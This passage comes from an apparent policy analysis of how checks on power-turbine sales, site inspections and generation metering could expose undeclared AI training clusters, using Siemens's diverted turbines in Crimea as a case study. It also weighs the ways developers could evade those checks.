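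These figures are probably a little low for a purpose-built site. Parshall studied small clusters that someone might hide in an ordinary building, and gives a range of 30% to 110% for cooling. At 30%, the same power station could run almost a quarter more chips. But a site without a grid connection needs spare capacity. If one of the four 235 MW units is out for maintenance, the other three can run about 310,000 to 380,000 Blackwell chips at the original cooling figure.

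Parshall also estimates that about 20,000 H100s would have to run constantly for two years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the point at which two of the eight proposals would ban training. The equivalent of 940,000 H100s could complete it in about 16 days, if all the chips could work on it with the same efficiency. A single order the size of TPE's could therefore power a cluster far above any of the proposed limits.

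### One order and five checks

Suppose a developer orders four turbines like those in Crimea for a 940 MW power station in a country that requires owners to register their AI clusters. The developer says that 600 MW will supply a registered cluster and that it will sell the other 340 MW to the grid. In fact, it plans to use the 340 MW, enough for 150,000 to 180,000 Blackwell chips, to power a second, unregistered cluster on the same site, which it will rent to an undisclosed customer.

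The table applies five checks to the Taman sale.

| Check | Would it have caught the Taman diversion? |
|---|---|
| Contract clause | No. Siemens had one, and TPE broke it. |
| Pre-shipment site visit | Only if Siemens had refused to ship until TPE laid foundations. |
| Installation by the seller | Yes. TPE would have had no foundation at Taman to put the turbines on. |
| Withheld commissioning | No. It delayed the plants but could not bring the turbines back. |
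| Later inspection | Possibly. Repeated visits might have caught the refit in early 2017. |

For the AI order, a contract clause would have to name the load and its operator as well as the site, and require the developer to impose the same terms on its customers. The clause could give the manufacturer or an inspector the right to enter the data halls and read the meters, and the other checks may depend on that access. The clause would not by itself reveal the second cluster. If the developer refused to sign, the manufacturer would have an early warning.

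An inspector who visits shortly before shipment might see more cooling equipment than a 600 MW cluster requires, since the cooling equipment for data centres of this size is hard to hide. The developer could avoid this by building the second hall after the visit. Baker and colleagues describe a more thorough check, modelled on nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare a facility with its design during construction and look for hidden rooms.

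The inspector should also ask about the grid connection. A power station that will sell 340 MW needs a line that can carry it and an agreement with the grid operator. If neither exists, the inspector has reason to doubt the developer's account before the turbines leave the factory. Siemens could have made a similar check on Taman.

In 2017, Siemens made it a rule in Russia that it would install its turbines itself. This check would have worked best against TPE, but it would add little for AI clusters, because it only ensures that a turbine goes to the right place, and these turbines already do. The engineers would see cables leaving the power station, but they might be gone before the chips arrived. At a site like Southaven, the engineers would be in a different state from the chips.

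A manufacturer can put pressure on a buyer by refusing to commission its turbines, but the refusal doesn't reveal what the turbines will power. The manufacturer would need some other reason to suspect the second cluster. If it had one, the pressure could be much greater than it was in Crimea, where Siemens's refusal delayed the first units by at most nine months. Parshall applies a formula to current rates of progress in AI hardware and methods, and finds that a training run longer than about four and a half months is not worth starting because a later run would overtake it. An AI company could therefore lose its place in the market during a nine-month delay, whereas the Russian government could wait.

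Later inspection would reveal the most. An inspector could compare the electricity the station generates with what the registered cluster uses and what the grid receives. If the station produces 900 MW, the cluster uses 600 MW and the grid receives nothing, something else on the site is using 300 MW. Much of this information already exists in the United States. Parshall notes that power stations there report their generation monthly and that grid operators meter any electricity a site exports.

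Utilities already use this method to find stolen power. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, compared readings from about 9,000 devices on its network to locate illegal cannabis farms. Parshall estimates that each farm drew 20–40 kW and that BC Hydro eventually cut annual theft by over 80%. A missing 300 MW would be far easier to notice, unless the developer had tampered with the meters.

The comparison would show an undeclared load but not who was using it. The inspector would have to enter the second hall to confirm that it contained AI chips, then examine rental contracts and access records to identify the customer. The site would need technicians and electricians who knew about the second hall, and they might help.

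### Substitutes and mobile turbines

A company that wanted to avoid checks on large turbines could buy small ones, as the Memphis site shows. It would need about 78 turbines of the average size there to reach 940 MW. That many machines would be hard to hide from an aircraft, but the company could buy them in small orders from several suppliers. Reciprocating engines, which are even smaller, pose the same problem. A rule could address this by applying to a site's total generating capacity instead of the size of each machine.

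The company could also use the grid. Parshall designed his method for that case, and he finds that grid data can often reveal a cluster as small as 16 H100s, which draws about 26 kW, if the cluster is not concealed. But he leaves off-grid power for future work, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a fairly easy way to avoid power monitoring at any scale. Turbine checks would therefore cover some of the sites that grid monitoring misses.

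Neither method would catch everything. A company could use an old power station without buying a new turbine. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* cites a lawful example of using existing generators, the plan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant for Microsoft. Governments could also use naval reactors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that these can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, and that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW.

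Developers could also split training across many small sites. Parshall calculates that about 130 sites with 16 H100s each could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two years. Each site could run on an ordinary commercial electricity connection, so turbine records would not reveal the network.

Turbine checks can be useful even for clusters above about 10 MW, although Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable at that size unless the owner actively conceals the site. Satellites can detect a site only once construction has begun, while a turbine order may come years earlier. Generation records can also show that a known site is using more power than its owner has declared.

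Mobile turbines again make location hard to verify, because a turbine that can leave on a truck may no longer be where an inspector saw it last month. Regulators have also disagreed about how to treat them. Mississippi's environmental agency considers the Southaven turbines portable and exempt from permits under state law, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that such turbines need permits.

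Leasing partly makes up for this, because the owner has a commercial reason to track its turbines and can write a right to take them back into the lease. SGTT had no such reason or right once TPE owned the Crimean turbines. An inspector can also start from the data centre, which is much harder to move than a turbine, and ask the operator to account for its electricity.

### Would manufacturers carry out the checks?

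Manufacturers have little reason to investigate customers whose purchases are legal, and they could lose orders by asking too many questions. Siemens's managers in Russia faced the same pressure with TPE.

The turbine shortage means manufacturers risk losing less business by being strict about end use. If GE Vernova delays one order, it has other customers waiting for the same production slot. Siemens risked losing business with the Russian state and had no obvious replacement for Technopromexport (TPE) as a buyer. A common legal duty to check end use would also stop careful manufacturers from losing orders to careless ones, at least in countries that adopted it, though manufacturers in China or Russia could remain outside.

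The whole market of 120 GW a year would amount to about 130 orders if each were for 940 MW, or 10,000 machines if each were a 12 MW turbine. A government could therefore inspect every large project but only some of the small ones.

The manufacturer also should not do all the checking. Its engineers know turbines but may not be able to recognise AI chips or judge who controls them, and an AI company would be reluctant to show the engineers its customer records. A public inspector could have the necessary powers and would not lose a sale by finding something wrong.

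### How far the Taman case applies

TPE was an unusual buyer because the Russian government backed it and Siemens had to sue it in Moscow. Many buyers of turbines for AI clusters are private companies in countries where a foreign manufacturer has a better chance in court. They also have investors and overseas customers to lose. A contract clause or a threat to withhold service could work much better against them than it would against TPE.

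The Taman case also became public because the turbines were large and the rule concerned a place where people could photograph them. Nobody knows how many buyers have broken promises in ways that were harder to see. One case can show how a check fails, but not how often buyers lie. For AI clusters, there is not yet a well-documented case of a buyer deceiving a turbine manufacturer about what the turbines would power.
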